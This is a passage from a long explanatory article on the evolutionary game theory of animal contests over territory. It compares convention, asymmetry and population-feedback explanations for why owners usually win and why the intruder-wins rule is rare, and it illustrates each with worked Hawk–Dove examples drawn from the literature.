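The proof also assumes that payoffs depend only on what the two contestants do. If fights kill owners and open up vacancies, an intruder's prospects depend on how other intruders behave, even though it never fights them. Kokko and colleagues found a partly mixed equilibrium in a model with this kind of feedback. Contest length can matter too. In the Hawk–Dove game without roles, Křivan and Cressman (2022) report that a mixture can persist even when the cost of fighting is low, if fights between Hawks last long enough. *Bimatrix games that include interaction times alter the evolutionary outcome*, by the same two researchers, reports that contest length also changes the outcome in games with roles.

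Small differences in payoff raise a subtler difficulty. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued in 1973 that players who appear to randomise may be responding to private differences in what they stand to gain. Suppose C is 10, the value of the prize to each contestant varies evenly between 3.9 and 4.1 from one contest to the next, and each contestant knows only its own value. If everyone fights when the value exceeds about 4.02, about 40% fight, and almost every contestant strictly prefers what it does. An observer would see the same mixture as before, but the rule is pure and meets the conditions for an ESS.

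Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Evolution and mixed strategies*, reconciled this argument with Selten's by asking how large an invasion such a population can withstand. In the example, Bourgeois mutants begin to spread once they exceed about 1% of the population. If the value varied between 3 and 5, the threshold would be about 10%. Binmore and Samuelson concluded that approximate mixtures are likely to persist when payoff differences are relatively important and players often misread their roles, and unlikely to otherwise. Their result leaves Selten's conclusion largely intact where possession is obvious and fights are damaging, but it matters more where using the roles would bring little benefit.

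A mixture can also persist when individuals learn from limited experience. The replicator equations assume that whichever action earns more on average becomes more common. In *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) instead let newcomers observe a few opponents and choose the best reply to what they saw. Suppose V is one-tenth of C and nearly everyone is Bourgeois. An owner that has seen nine intruders, one of which fought, will estimate the risk of a fight at one in nine and give way. An intruder that has seen a single owner, which happened to retreat, will fight. Such mistakes can accumulate until the population abandons the Bourgeois rule.

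If all newcomers choose by this method from samples of the same size, and that size is at least two, the population still ends up at a pure rule from almost any start. But a mixture can attract the population from almost anywhere if some newcomers see very few opponents and others see more, provided that V/C is not too close to one-half. The students in Oprea and colleagues' experiment could see the average behaviour of all their opponents at every moment. Arigapudi and colleagues predict that if each student saw only one opponent at a time, the two groups would often fail to separate.

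## The asymmetry view: owners win because they are stronger or have more to lose

If owners would win most fights anyway, intruders have reason to retreat even without a convention. Parker developed this idea in *Assessment strategy and the evolution of fighting behaviour* (1974). In *Resource Holding Potential* (2019), Allen traces the concept of fighting ability to Parker's paper.

Owners tend to be stronger than intruders because the winner of a fight keeps the territory and the loser leaves. Suppose challengers arrive in random order and the stronger animal always wins. After one fight, the owner is the stronger of two animals, and the next challenger has a one-in-three chance of being the strongest of the three and displacing it. After nine fights, the owner has a ten-in-eleven chance of winning the next. An intruder that knew only that its opponent was the owner would then expect to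 lose.

Kokko and colleagues attribute this explanation to Parker and to a 1984 paper by Olof Leimar and Magnus Enquist, and included it in one version of their model. Half the animals began life strong, and a strong animal always beat a weak one. In one run, 94% of owners were strong at equilibrium, compared with 48% of floaters. But strong animals accumulate among owners only if intruders keep fighting. If all intruders retreated on sight, territories would go to whoever found them empty, and owners would not need to be stronger than anyone else. Accumulated strength therefore explains owners' success better where takeovers still happen than where no one challenges owners.

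Holding a resource can also make an animal a better fighter, and this advantage passes to whichever animal holds the resource next. Kokko and colleagues cite evidence that butterflies warm up while they bask in a sunlit patch, though later work questioned this. They also cite evidence that animals defending a burrow have the better fighting position. A male dung fly already mounted on a female has a similar advantage over an attacker.

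### A higher stake for the owner

A territory may be worth more to the animal that has learned it. Haley, in *Resource-holding power asymmetries, the prior residence effect, and reproductive payoffs*, distinguishes this from the possibility that the owner knows more about what the territory is worth. *Residency in white-eared hummingbirds (Hylocharis leucotis)* notes that such knowledge could motivate residents to win even against stronger intruders. The two explanations make different predictions for poor territories. Suppose half the territories are worth 8 and half are worth 2, and an intruder cannot tell them apart. It should fight as if the prize were worth 5, so owners would be more motivated than intruders on good territories and less motivated on bad ones.

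The Hawk–Dove game shows how much a difference in stakes matters. Let the prize be worth v to an owner and w to an intruder, both below C, and let each player be the owner half the time. If a share x of the population is Bourgeois and the rest is anti-Bourgeois, the average payoffs are

Bourgeois: ½[xv + (1 − x)(v − C)/2] + ½(1 − x)w/2

anti-Bourgeois: ½xv/2 + ½[x(w − C)/2 + (1 − x)w]

In each line, the first term is the payoff as owner and the second is the payoff as intruder. Bourgeois earns [v − w + (2x − 1)C]/4 more than anti-Bourgeois, so it spreads once

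x > 1/2 − (v − w)/(2C)

With v = 5, w = 4 and C = 10, the threshold is 45%, compared with 50% when the stakes are equal. The owner's extra stake makes Bourgeois somewhat easier to establish, but a population that is 60% anti-Bourgeois will still become entirely anti-Bourgeois. Even with v = 9 and w = 1, the threshold is 10%, so anti-Bourgeois remains stable once more than 90% of the population follows it.

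The opposite rule, under which owners yield to intruders, disappears only when the territory is worth more to the owner than the cost of losing a fight, because the owner then does better to fight whatever the intruder does. A simulation exercise from Emory University sets the cost at 12 and the territory's value at 9 for intruders and 12.5 for owners. Owners end up as Hawks and intruders as Doves, even if almost all owners start as Doves and almost all intruders as Hawks.

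A small difference can nevertheless be decisive if the population starts out ignoring ownership. With v = 5, w = 4 and C = 10, owners and intruders in such a population would both settle at playing Hawk 45% of the time. Against these opponents, an owner gains 0.25 by fighting rather than retreating, and an intruder loses 0.25. Owners therefore become more aggressive and intruders less so, until everyone is Bourgeois. Maynard Smith and Parker found the same in contests of display. Mutants could invade a population that ignored the difference if they persisted when they had more to gain, but not if they persisted when they had less to gain.

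### Judging strength and stake together

In display contests, an animal deters its opponent by its readiness to persist. Like the untested threats in Berger and De Silva's model, this readiness can drift if everyone follows a convention. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981), asked what would happen if animals occasionally fought when they should have retreated, so that selection acted on how long the favoured animal persisted. They found that if the difference between the contestants affects their payoffs, persistence settles at a level where the only stable rule is for the animal with the lower fighting ability or the smaller stake to retreat.

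The two differences may point in opposite directions. Let V_A and V_B be the values of the prize to contestants A and B, and K_A and K_B the rates at which the contest costs them fitness. Parker and Rubenstein's rule is that A fights and B retreats if

V_A/K_A > V_B/K_B

Each ratio is the time a contestant could spend before its losses equalled the value of the prize. Suppose an owner values a territory at 5 and loses 1 per minute, while an intruder values it at 6 but loses 2 per minute. The owner breaks even at five minutes and the intruder at three, so the intruder should leave even though it has more to gain.

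Parker and Rubenstein allowed some role for convention. If the two roles are fairly similar, an "owner wins" rule may hold as long as owners tend to be the favoured side and an individual cannot tell when it would gain by breaking the rule. Ownership then serves as a rough guide to which side is stronger or has more to lose. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, show that this model of display contests generally has a continuum of asymmetric equilibria if contestants have private information, such as how hungry they are.

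### When ownership overrides strength

In a 1979 working paper and a 1981 article, both titled *The role of asymmetries in animal contests*, Peter Hammerstein studied contests in which ownership and size may favour different animals. In the model, relative size affects payoffs because it changes the odds in a fight, but ownership does not affect them. According to Haley's summary, Hammerstein concluded that animals should base their decision on one dominant asymmetry, which need not be the one that affects the fight.

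Matsumura and Kobayashi, in *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals*, extended Hammerstein's model and arrived at the same stability conditions as Maynard Smith and Parker. With V = 4 and C = 10, a rule that owners win is stable if an owner would win more than about 29% of fights. If the owner would win 35%, an intruder that attacks has an expected payoff of 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 10 = −0.9, so it does better to retreat even though the owner is weaker. If the owner would win only 25%, the intruder's expected payoff is 0.5 and it should attack. An ageing animal could therefore keep its privileges for some time after a rival had become stronger, then lose them abruptly.

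Under these conditions, an owner's advantages in strength and stakes may together rule out anti-Bourgeois even if each is too small to do so alone. When stakes differ, the stability of "owner wins" depends on the intruder's stake, because the intruder must be willing to retreat. The stability of anti-Bourgeois depends on the owner's stake, v, and anti-Bourgeois stops being stable once owners win more than C/(v + C) of their fights. With C = 10, this limit is 67% if the prize is worth 5 to the owner and 56% if it is worth 8.

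Hammerstein's result seems to conflict with Parker and Rubenstein's because they studied different contests. In Hawk–Dove, losing a fight always reduces fitness by C, so even a weaker owner is dangerous. In Parker and Rubenstein's display contests, the danger depends on how long the owner has evolved to persist. Convention should therefore override strength more easily in species whose members can injure each other than in those whose members only wear each other down.

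### The desperado argument

Grafen challenged the convention view for contests over a lasting territory that an animal needs in order to breed. General respect for owners makes such a territory more valuable, because whoever wins it will probably keep it. Respect also leaves animals without a territory with less to lose by fighting, because an intruder that always retreats will breed only if it happens to find a vacancy. If vacancies are very rare, it has almost no chance of breeding to lose, so C approaches zero. V then exceeds C, and Bourgeois is no longer stable. Grafen calls this the desperado effect.

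Suppose a territory brings its holder 6 offspring, and an intruder that keeps retreating has a one-in-ten chance of finding a vacancy. An intruder that retreats can then expect 0.6 offspring. Even if the loser of a fight always dies, C is only 0.6, while V is 5.4. An intruder that fights an equal opponent can expect 3 offspring, so retreating would be better only if the chance of finding a vacancy were greater than one in two.

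The argument also counts against a simple version of the asymmetry view, in which a strong owner only has to display its strength to make the intruder leave. If the owner in the example would win four fights out of five, fighting would still give the intruder 1.2 offspring, twice as many as retreating, so owners would have to fight to keep their territories. Grafen therefore distinguishes respect for ownership from respect for owners, who hold territories because they are better fighters.

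Grafen calls an asymmetry divisive if, were everyone to respect it, some individuals would be bound to lose every contest from some point in their lives onwards. Ownership is one example. Adult size is another, because the smallest adult would always have to give way. Age is not divisive if older animals win, because a young animal that gives way can expect to win later and would lose that chance if it died in a fight. If younger animals won, old animals could not expect to win later and would have no reason to respect the rule.

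The argument requires that territories last, breeding depends on having one, and vacancies are rare. The speckled wood butterfly meets none of these conditions, because its patches of sunlight soon disappear, new ones keep forming, and males probably also mate elsewhere. Grafen accepts that Bourgeois may be stable there. Bourgeois may also settle disputes between male lions over a single female, because a lion that gives way will have other chances to mate. Grafen concludes that the convention can settle only contests whose outcome is not very important to the animals.

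Kokko and colleagues reply that an owner facing eviction has just as much to lose. In the example, an evicted owner would join the intruders waiting for a vacancy and, like them, could expect 0.6 offspring. If the intruder should risk its life for the territory, so should the owner. Desperation alone therefore cannot explain why owners usually win, because it makes both sides fight. The reply does not restore the Bourgeois rule, since an intruder still does better to attack. How desperate intruders become also depends on how often owners die, which the model of floaters and vacancies includes.

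Grafen attributes owners' success partly to superior strength, but he also argues that observers overestimate how often owners win real contests. An animal looking for a vacancy has to provoke any owner into showing itself, and then leaves. An animal looking for a weak owner may test several before it attacks one. An observer would record a series of easy victories for owners and a single serious fight, even though the intruder never respected ownership. In Parker's 1974 model of a similar search, ownership gave no advantage in escalated fights.

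### Where the predictions differ

The two views differ most in what they predict for evenly matched rivals. Under a pure convention, the owner of a territory wins at once even if its opponent is exactly as strong. If animals instead judge each other's strength, these contests should be the longest, because it takes time to find out who is stronger.

Maynard Smith and Parker worked out an example with rams that butt heads in rounds. The prize is worth 10, and losing each successive round costs 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16. Each ram knows how unequal the match is but not which of the two is stronger. If the stronger ram wins 95% of rounds, a ram should give up after losing the first round; if the stronger ram wins 70%, it should give up only after losing the third. If the rams are equal, 28% give up after losing the first round and the rest continue to the fourth. According to American Scientist's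 *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games*, experiments on a variety of animals have found that contests last longer between near-equals, though damselflies were an exception.

The asymmetry view also predicts that a larger intruder will often win. In Hammerstein's model, an intruder can also win under a convention, but only if it is much stronger than the owner. An animal judging strength alone should challenge any weaker owner. *Dung fly struggles* reports that attackers persist for less time against relatively larger owners, which suggests that they respond to size as well as possession. Haley found that the winners of fights between male elephant seals were usually either heavier newcomers or lighter residents, so neither weight nor residence alone determined the winner.

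Role swaps like the one in Kummer's baboon experiment do not settle whether owners win by convention. A change of winner counts against a lasting difference in strength, but the winner should also change if holding the resource provides warmth, a better position or useful knowledge. Timing can help separate these explanations. A convention should work as soon as both animals can see who arrived first, whereas an advantage from warming up or learning the territory should grow with time in possession.

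## The population-feedback view: how vacancies and deaths favour owners

Most of the models so far treat V and C as fixed numbers, but both depend on how the population behaves, as the desperado argument showed. If owners die at a rate of 0.1 a year, an unchallenged owner keeps its territory for ten years on average. If it fights twice a year and loses half its fights, it keeps the territory for only about eleven months. C changes as well, because deaths in fights alter how long a floater must wait for a vacancy.

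Kokko and colleagues credit the case against fixed payoffs to Eshel and Sansone, who re-examined the Bourgeois strategy in 1995, and to Houston and McNamara, who called for self-consistent models, in which payoffs follow from the population's own behaviour. Eshel and Sansone argued that fights keep turning owners into intruders and intruders into owners, so the roles remain arbitrary and anti-Bourgeois can persist. Kokko and colleagues reached a different conclusion after including the number of floaters and each floater's chance of finding a vacancy, both of which fighting changes. The field's standard tool, the replicator equation, tracks the shares of strategies but leaves out such numbers. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) note in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* that it remains the most widely used equation after half a century.

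### A model with births, deaths and vacancies

In Kokko and colleagues' model, every animal is either an owner or a floater. When a floater finds an occupied territory, the owner plays Hawk with probability x and the floater with probability y. The outcomes are those of the Hawk–Dove game between evenly matched animals, except that the loser of a fight either dies or leaves.

Only owners breed, and their offspring start life as floaters. One unit of time is the time an owner takes to produce one offspring. Four quantities are fixed for each population:

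- μ_O, the rate at which owners die from causes other than fights, which must be below 1 or the population dies out;
- μ_F, the same rate for floaters;
- r, the number of occupied territories that a floater inspects per unit of time;
- δ, the probability that the loser of a fight dies.

Everything else depends on how the animals behave. Let n be the number of floaters per territory. The total death rates of owners and floaters are

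m_O = μ_O + xynrδ/2

m_F = μ_F + xyrδ/2

An owner receives nr visits per unit of time. A share xy of these visits leads to fights. The owner loses half of the fights and dies in a share δ of those losses. A floater makes r visits per unit of time, so n does not appear in its equation.

Births add one floater per territory in each unit of time. Deaths among floaters remove m_F × n, and each dead owner removes one more, because a floater takes its place. The number of floaters therefore changes at the rate

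dn/dt = 1 − m_F n − m_O

and settles at

n = (1 − m_O)/m_F = (1 − μ_O)/(μ_F + rxyδ)

Finally, each floater finds vacancies at the rate

v = μ_O/n

In this model, only owners' deaths from causes other than fighting open vacancies, because the winner of a fatal fight immediately occupies the territory. Fighting instead improves a floater's prospects by killing its competitors.

### Why floaters hold back and owners do not

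The model's payoffs translate into the V and C of the Hawk–Dove game. If w_O and w_F are the expected reproductive success of an owner and a floater, winning a territory is worth V = w_O − w_F. A loser dies with probability δ, so C = δw_F. V and C are the same for an owner defending its territory as for a floater trying to win one.

If owners always defend, a floater gains by challenging them as long as V is greater than C, which is the case when

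v < μ_F/δ

Floaters should fight if vacancies are hard to find, if they will probably die soon anyway, or if losing is seldom fatal. But v rises as floaters fight more. In one of Kokko and colleagues' examples, owners and floaters both die of other causes at a rate of 0.5, each floater inspects ten territories per unit of time, and half of all losers die. With owners that always defend, the equations give these values:

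| Encounters in which floaters challenge | Floaters per territory (n) | Vacancies found per floater (v) | V/C | Better for a floater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | Fighting |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| All | 0.09 | 5.5 | 0.57 | Retreating |

If no floater challenges, a rare challenger does well. If all of them challenge, so few survive that a floater that waits soon finds a vacancy. The population settles where floaters challenge in 10% of encounters. Deaths among floaters make V equal to C and keep them equal, which would happen only by coincidence if payoffs were fixed. If floaters become more aggressive, C rises above V and selection makes floaters more cautious again.

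Owners' aggression does not limit itself in this way. As more owners defend their territories, more floaters die and fewer challengers arrive. A territory that rivals seldom challenge is worth more, which increases the benefit of defending it. At the point where floaters are indifferent between fighting and retreating, an owner facing a determined challenger is indifferent too. But most of the floaters it meets will retreat. An owner that plays Hawk always keeps its territory against these floaters, whereas one that plays Dove loses it half the time. The owner therefore does best to defend in every encounter.

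### Four possible equilibria

Kokko and colleagues found that only four kinds of equilibrium can be stable. In three of them, owners always defend, and the equilibrium depends on the value of

y* = μ_F[1 − (1 + δ)μ_O]/(δ²rμ_O)

| Equilibrium | Owners | Floaters | Stable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full respect (Bourgeois)** | Always defend | Never challenge | μ_O > 1/(1 + δ) |
| **Partial respect** | Always defend | Challenge with probability y* | y* is between 0 and 1 |
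| **No respect** | Always defend | Always challenge | y* > 1 |
| **Anti-Bourgeois** | Always yield | Always take over | rδ(1 − μ_O)/μ_F + (1 + δ)μ_O > 1 |

A population in which everyone plays Dove is never stable, and neither is one in which owners defend only some of the time.

An undisturbed owner leaves 1/μ_O offspring on average, and only one of them can eventually take its place. If everyone respects owners, a young floater's chance of ever breeding is therefore μ_O. Even if every loser dies, as in the earlier example of Grafen's desperado argument, full respect lasts only if this chance is above one-half. In a species whose owners leave ten offspring each, the chance is only one-tenth, so full respect would not last.

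Partial respect can survive in such a species. For example, if both background death rates are 0.1, every loser dies, and each floater inspects ten territories per unit of time, then floaters challenge in 8% of encounters. Vacancies are too rare for every floater to always defer, but most encounters can still end without a fight. Partial respect also explains why floaters approach occupied territories at all, which is puzzling under full respect.

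With feedback, the opposite rule, Anti-Bourgeois, is still stable whenever full or partial respect for ownership is, and sometimes when neither is. This holds even though the model lets owners lose one territory after another. If owners everywhere yield and floaters find them quickly, an evicted owner soon has another territory, so fighting to keep the first one is not worth the risk of death.

### Starting from universal fighting

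Since both rules can be stable, the outcome depends on where a population starts. Kokko and colleagues started with a population in which everyone always fights, reasoning that animals with no respect for ownership would contest every territory.

With fixed payoffs and evenly matched animals, this starting point favours neither side, and the population would approach the unstable mixture. Kokko and colleagues' equations for selection break the tie. For animals of equal fighting ability, they reduce to

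dx/dt = (nr/2)(V − Cy)

dy/dt = (r/2)(V − Cx)

These resemble the equations for fixed payoffs, but V and C now change with x and y, and the first line contains n. In the example, when every individual fights, there are only 0.09 floaters per territory. Each floater meets ten owners per unit of time, while each owner meets 0.9 floaters. Selection against fighting is therefore eleven times as strong among floaters, and their aggression falls first. Once y drops below V/C, owners do better by defending, and the population moves to partial respect.

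To find out how general this is, Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of parameters, with μ_O, μ_F and δ between 0 and 1 and r between 0 and 10. Starting from universal fighting,

- 592 populations evolved full or partial respect for owners;
- 398 continued to fight over every territory;
- 10 became anti-Bourgeois.

In the ten exceptions, floaters had an average background death rate of 0.015, and owners died 44 times as fast on average. This fits the selection equations, because floaters that live so long can outnumber owners even if everyone fights, and when they do, owners' aggression falls first. Kokko and colleagues consider such a pattern of deaths extremely unlikely in nature.

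Real species are not spread evenly over these ranges, so the 592 populations are not evidence that about 60% of species should respect owners. The condition for full respect holds in about 31% of random draws, so at most about half of the 592 can have reached full respect. In every population that did, an undisturbed owner leaves fewer than two offspring. Among more fertile animals, the model's realistic outcomes are partial respect and constant fighting. A more informative result is that respect for owners evolved about 59 times as often as the opposite rule, even though owners had no advantage in strength or stakes.

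### Adding differences in strength

In the version of the model with strong and weak animals, a strong animal beats a weak one with probability (1 + a)/2, so strength makes no difference when a = 0 and the stronger animal always wins when a = 1. Animals know whether they are owners or floaters, but not how strong they or their opponents are.

In an example where equally strong floaters challenge owners in about 40% of encounters, setting a to 1 lowers this to about 23%, because most owners are then strong and floaters hold back more. Strength can also change which equilibrium a population reaches. In an example where 35% of losers die, raising a from 0 to 1 moves the population from no respect to partial respect, although floaters still challenge in 78% of encounters. Kokko and colleagues conclude that differences in strength reinforce a tendency that population feedback already creates.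 Their model probably understates the role of strength in species whose members can assess each other before fighting.

Strength has a larger effect on who wins than on who is willing to fight. In the example with equal fighters, owners win half of their fights but keep their territories in about 80% of encounters, because most floaters never challenge. When fighters differ in strength, owners win about 73% of fights and keep their territories in about 94% of encounters. Kokko and colleagues urge biologists to measure how often intruders are willing to fight as well as who wins, because accumulated strength can make owners win most fights even where floaters always challenge.

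### How much depends on the assumptions

The outcome depends on the population's starting point. Kokko and colleagues' result implies that respect for owners is likely to evolve from general fighting, but a population that had somehow become anti-Bourgeois would stay that way. Some populations in which owners were already hesitant to defend would also move towards anti-Bourgeois behaviour.

Fights must also be dangerous. If losers never died, C would be zero and every floater would challenge every owner. In the earlier example, cutting the death rate among losers from 50% to 10% replaces partial respect with universal fighting. The model leaves out non-fatal injuries and wasted energy, which would give floaters other reasons to hold back. It also assumes that winners never die of their wounds. Kokko and colleagues point out that such deaths would open vacancies and so strengthen the effect.

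In Kokko and colleagues' model, a successful floater evicts or kills the owner. *Facing the crowd* models floaters that instead try to join the owner as a subordinate. Owners in that model put less effort into defence as floaters become more numerous, whereas Kokko and colleagues' owners remain aggressive. One model measures effort and the other the probability of a fight, but the contrast still suggests that owners' unconditional defence depends partly on the lack of any compromise short of eviction. In both models, differences in fighting ability had only a small effect.

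### Later models

Argasinski and Rudnicki, in *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state*, track how many carriers of each strategy are owners and how many are intruders at any time. Intruders inspect a limited number of nest sites at random. They settle in a site if it is empty and play the Hawk–Dove game if it is not. The fitness of a strategy works out as

qB − D

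where q is the share of its carriers that own a nest site, B is the advantage in births and background survival that a site provides, and D is the rate at which its carriers die in contests. An aggressive strategy can raise q by winning more sites but pays for it with a higher D.

When only Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois competed in the simulations, whichever began with more than half the population won, just as it would with fixed payoffs. Adding some Hawks or Doves lowered the share Bourgeois needed to win. As in Kokko and colleagues' model, the owners' advantage therefore depends on how the rest of the population behaves, and changes of role and a shortage of nest sites do not create it by themselves.

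Another simulation began with 70 animals, divided equally among Hawk, Dove, Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois, and 10,000 nest sites. Animals had a 40% chance of surviving a fight between two Hawks. The population ended up mostly Bourgeois, with a small share of Hawks. This resembles partial respect, except that a few individuals attack every owner they meet while the rest attack none. Argasinski and Rudnicki ran simulations for only a few sets of parameters, so their results do not show how common this outcome is. They also doubt that one explanation will cover every kind of possession, and expect that a species might respect nest sites but not food.

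Feedback can also arise without deaths or vacancies, as it does in the model of theft in *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017). A thief takes an amount T if the owner does nothing and a smaller amount S if the owner attacks, but an attack harms both animals. Owners gain by attacking if T − S is greater than the harm to themselves. This condition does not depend on how common theft is, so owners evolve either to attack every thief or to attack none. Intruders can instead search elsewhere, but they gain less from searching as more animals do it, so they can evolve to steal only some of the time. The result is again a fixed rule for owners and a mixed one for intruders, but here the cause is crowding among the animals that search elsewhere.

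Hinsch and Komdeur then let intruders learn how aggressive each owner is, from experience or by watching it deal with others. Defence can then benefit the owner even if it saves nothing during the theft (T = S), because it discourages later thieves. Suppose an owner loses 2 to a thief whether or not it attacks, and loses another 1 if it does. It attacks half of all thieves and suffers theft in 40% of encounters. Attacking more often benefits the owner if each increase of 10 percentage points in its attack rate reduces the frequency of theft by more than 1.6 points.

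The argument requires owners to differ in aggressiveness, since otherwise intruders would gain nothing by noticing how aggressive an owner is. These differences can come from age, condition or mutation. Intruders then evolve to avoid the more aggressive owners, which favours more aggression among owners. Hinsch and Komdeur restrict the argument to resources an intruder can take in part, such as a carcass or the food on a territory, and exclude contests over a whole territory.

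## Why the opposite rule, in which intruders win, is rare

The basic Hawk–Dove game and the population-feedback model both allow anti-Bourgeois, but biologists have rarely reported it. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which intruders systematically attack and owners systematically retreat. The advantage view explains this rarity more easily than the convention view, under which a population could settle on either rule. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) cites a 2015 review by Tom Sherratt and Mike Mesterton-Gibbons for the point that, in theory, people might just as easily coordinate on anti-Bourgeois. It then asks how a theory of property can rest on a model that conflicts with the ordinary understanding of property.

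### Two reported exceptions

*Oecobius civitas* is a tiny Mexican spider that lives in the dark on the undersides of rocks. J. Wesley Burgess reported in 1976 that when one of these spiders is disturbed in its hiding place, it often enters another spider's, and the resident leaves without attacking. The resident may then displace a third spider, and so on until one spider finds an empty hiding place.

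Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams suggested in American Scientist in 1998 that the spider might be a true example of anti-Bourgeois if owners have little advantage in fights and displaced spiders have a good chance of surviving until they find another site. They called this a conjecture because nobody had measured the spiders' fighting ability. The only way to measure it is to provoke real fights, which is difficult in such a reclusive species. They also noted that nobody had seen these chains of displacement in any other colonial spider. Another reason for caution is that the chains begin with a disturbed spider running for cover, and such a spider may not behave like a challenger looking for a territory.

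The other case is the goldeye, a North American freshwater fish that Fernet and Smith studied in captivity, also in 1976. A tank limits where an evicted fish can go, so wild goldeye may behave differently.

Biologists may have overlooked some cases, because they could reasonably conclude that a newcomer who displaced an owner without a fight was stronger. But a population in which owners always gave way would be hard to miss, because territories would change hands at almost every visit.

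### The infinite regress

In 1982, Maynard Smith proposed an explanation that became known as the infinite-regress argument. If newcomers always win, each winner becomes the owner and soon loses to the next newcomer. Animals would spend their lives changing places, and none would keep a territory long enough to breed.

In this form, the argument shows only that the rule is bad for the population. Maynard Smith and Price had rejected the same kind of reasoning when others used it to explain restrained fighting. For the regress to eliminate anti-Bourgeois, some individual must gain by breaking the rule. But an owner that refused to move would still face an intruder certain to fight.

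*Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2014) models contests in which the same two animals meet again with a fixed probability w, and both taking over a site and giving one up can reduce fitness. In this model, Bourgeois is the only stable convention if w and the fitness lost by fighting are both above certain thresholds, which depend on the fitness lost when a site changes owners.

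A simplified example shows where the thresholds come from. Suppose a site is worth 4 to whichever animal holds it when breeding starts, and a newcomer spends 1 on settling in. After each contest, the two animals meet again before breeding with probability w. In an anti-Bourgeois population, a newcomer that takes the site will lose it at the next meeting, so each takeover is worth

4(1 − w) − 1

If w is 0.5, this equals 1, and intruders benefit from taking the site. If losing a fight lowers an animal's payoff by 10, owners benefit from giving way. The intruder-wins rule is therefore stable, even though the site changes hands twice on average before breeding, which wastes half its value, while two Bourgeois animals would waste none.

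If w is 0.9, a takeover is worth −0.6, so an intruder does better to leave the owner alone. The threshold is w = 0.75, where the site changes hands four times on average and the combined cost of settling in equals the site's value. If moving out also costs the evicted owner 1, the threshold falls to 0.6.

Bourgeois is stable in this example if losing a fight costs more than 3, which is the value of the site minus the cost of settling in. Above both thresholds, respect for owners is therefore the only convention that can last.

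The infinite regress can eliminate anti-Bourgeois, but only if the animals meet often enough and moving reduces their fitness enough. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt had not expected such an inefficient rule to survive.

Repeated meetings also encourage some respect for owners when losing a fight does little harm. If losing a fight reduces the payoff by only 2 in the example, everyone plays Hawk when contests happen just once. With repeated meetings, an intruder that defeats a Hawk has to defeat it again at every later meeting to keep the site until breeding. Once w is above about 0.29, attacking is no longer worthwhile in a population of Hawks, and Bourgeois mutants can spread. The population settles at a mixture of Hawk and Bourgeois, so intruders respect some owners and challenge others.

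### When the loser can look elsewhere

The example assumes that the same two animals keep competing for one site. In 1992, Mesterton-Gibbons analysed a different kind of repeated contest, which the American Scientist article describes. In this model, each animal needs a site to breed but does not know how long it has to find one. It searches at random, and if it finds an occupied site, it can fight for the site or keep searching. There are more sites than animals. Any animal that loses a serious fight is too badly injured to search again, and the winner may be injured too.

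The result depends heavily on the owner's chance of winning a fight. If owners win 70% of fights, and we ignore injuries to winners and later challenges, an intruder does better to walk away when its chance of eventually finding an empty site is above 30%, but an owner does so only when this chance is above 70%. As predators become less common, animals have longer to search and are more likely to find a site. Intruders therefore stop fighting before owners do, and the population becomes Bourgeois.

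If owners win only half their fights, both thresholds are 50%, and this comparison no longer favours owners. In the full model, a population of Hawks then becomes anti-Bourgeois as predation falls. One likely reason is that injured owners give up their sites to any attacker, at least in the version of the model that Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues published in 2014, so an intruder that never attacks misses the chance to take those sites.

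Mesterton-Gibbons concluded that possession could not work as a pure convention in such contests, because the owner needed a real advantage. The rarity of the anti-Bourgeois rule is therefore evidence that owners win because they have such an advantage, at least in species that need a lasting territory to breed. His conclusion also explains why he and Adams wanted to know how well *Oecobius* owners fight.

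### Mistakes about who is the owner

An owner may be away when a newcomer arrives, and the newcomer may then take itself for the owner. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues added such mistakes to both single and repeated contests. In their model, a fraction θ of intruders believe they are owners, while true owners never make a mistake. If animals fight with probability v₁ when they think they are owners and v₂ when they think they are intruders, an intruder attacks with probability

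θv₁ + (1 − θ)v₂

If intruders mistake their role with probability θ, an intruder attacks with probability θ in a Bourgeois population, where only mistaken intruders attack, and with probability 1 − θ in an anti-Bourgeois population, where only mistaken intruders hold back.

The standard Hawk–Dove payoffs show how mistakes can undermine anti-Bourgeois. Suppose the prize is worth 8, losing a fight costs 10, and one intruder in four believes it is the owner. An animal that thinks it is the owner can expect these payoffs:

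| Population | Its actual role | If it fights | If it gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anti-Bourgeois** | Owner | 1.25 | 1 |
| **Anti-Bourgeois** | Mistaken intruder | 8 | 4 |
| **Bourgeois** | Owner | 5.75 | 3 |
| **Bourgeois** | Mistaken intruder | −1 | 0 |

If animals never mistook their roles, an anti-Bourgeois owner would always face an attack, and fighting back would earn −1. But when a quarter of intruders hold back because they think they are owners, an owner willing to fight takes the whole prize from them, which is enough to make fighting worthwhile. An intruder that thinks it is the owner also gains by fighting, because the real owner gives way. Animals that think they are owners therefore start to fight, and the anti-Bourgeois rule collapses.

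The Bourgeois rule survives even when some intruders mistake themselves for owners. These intruders lose by fighting, but four out of five animals that think they are owners are right, and they gain more by fighting than the mistaken intruders lose. Intruders that know their role still do best to retreat.

If the prize is worth only 3 and everything else stays the same, losses from occasional fights between two apparent owners make Bourgeois unstable, and only anti-Bourgeois is stable. With a quarter of intruders mistaken and a lost fight reducing the payoff by 10, only Bourgeois is stable if the prize is worth between 6 and 10. Both rules are stable between 4 and 6, and only anti-Bourgeois is stable below 4.

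Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to Bourgeois overall. They found that mistakes can widen the range of conditions in which Bourgeois is stable in a single contest. The effect on repeated contests is more important, because Bourgeois had previously needed owners to be more likely to win fights there, but can evolve without that advantage when intruders make mistakes. A probable reason is that mistakes leave some owners undisturbed in an anti-Bourgeois population, which makes defending a site more worthwhile.

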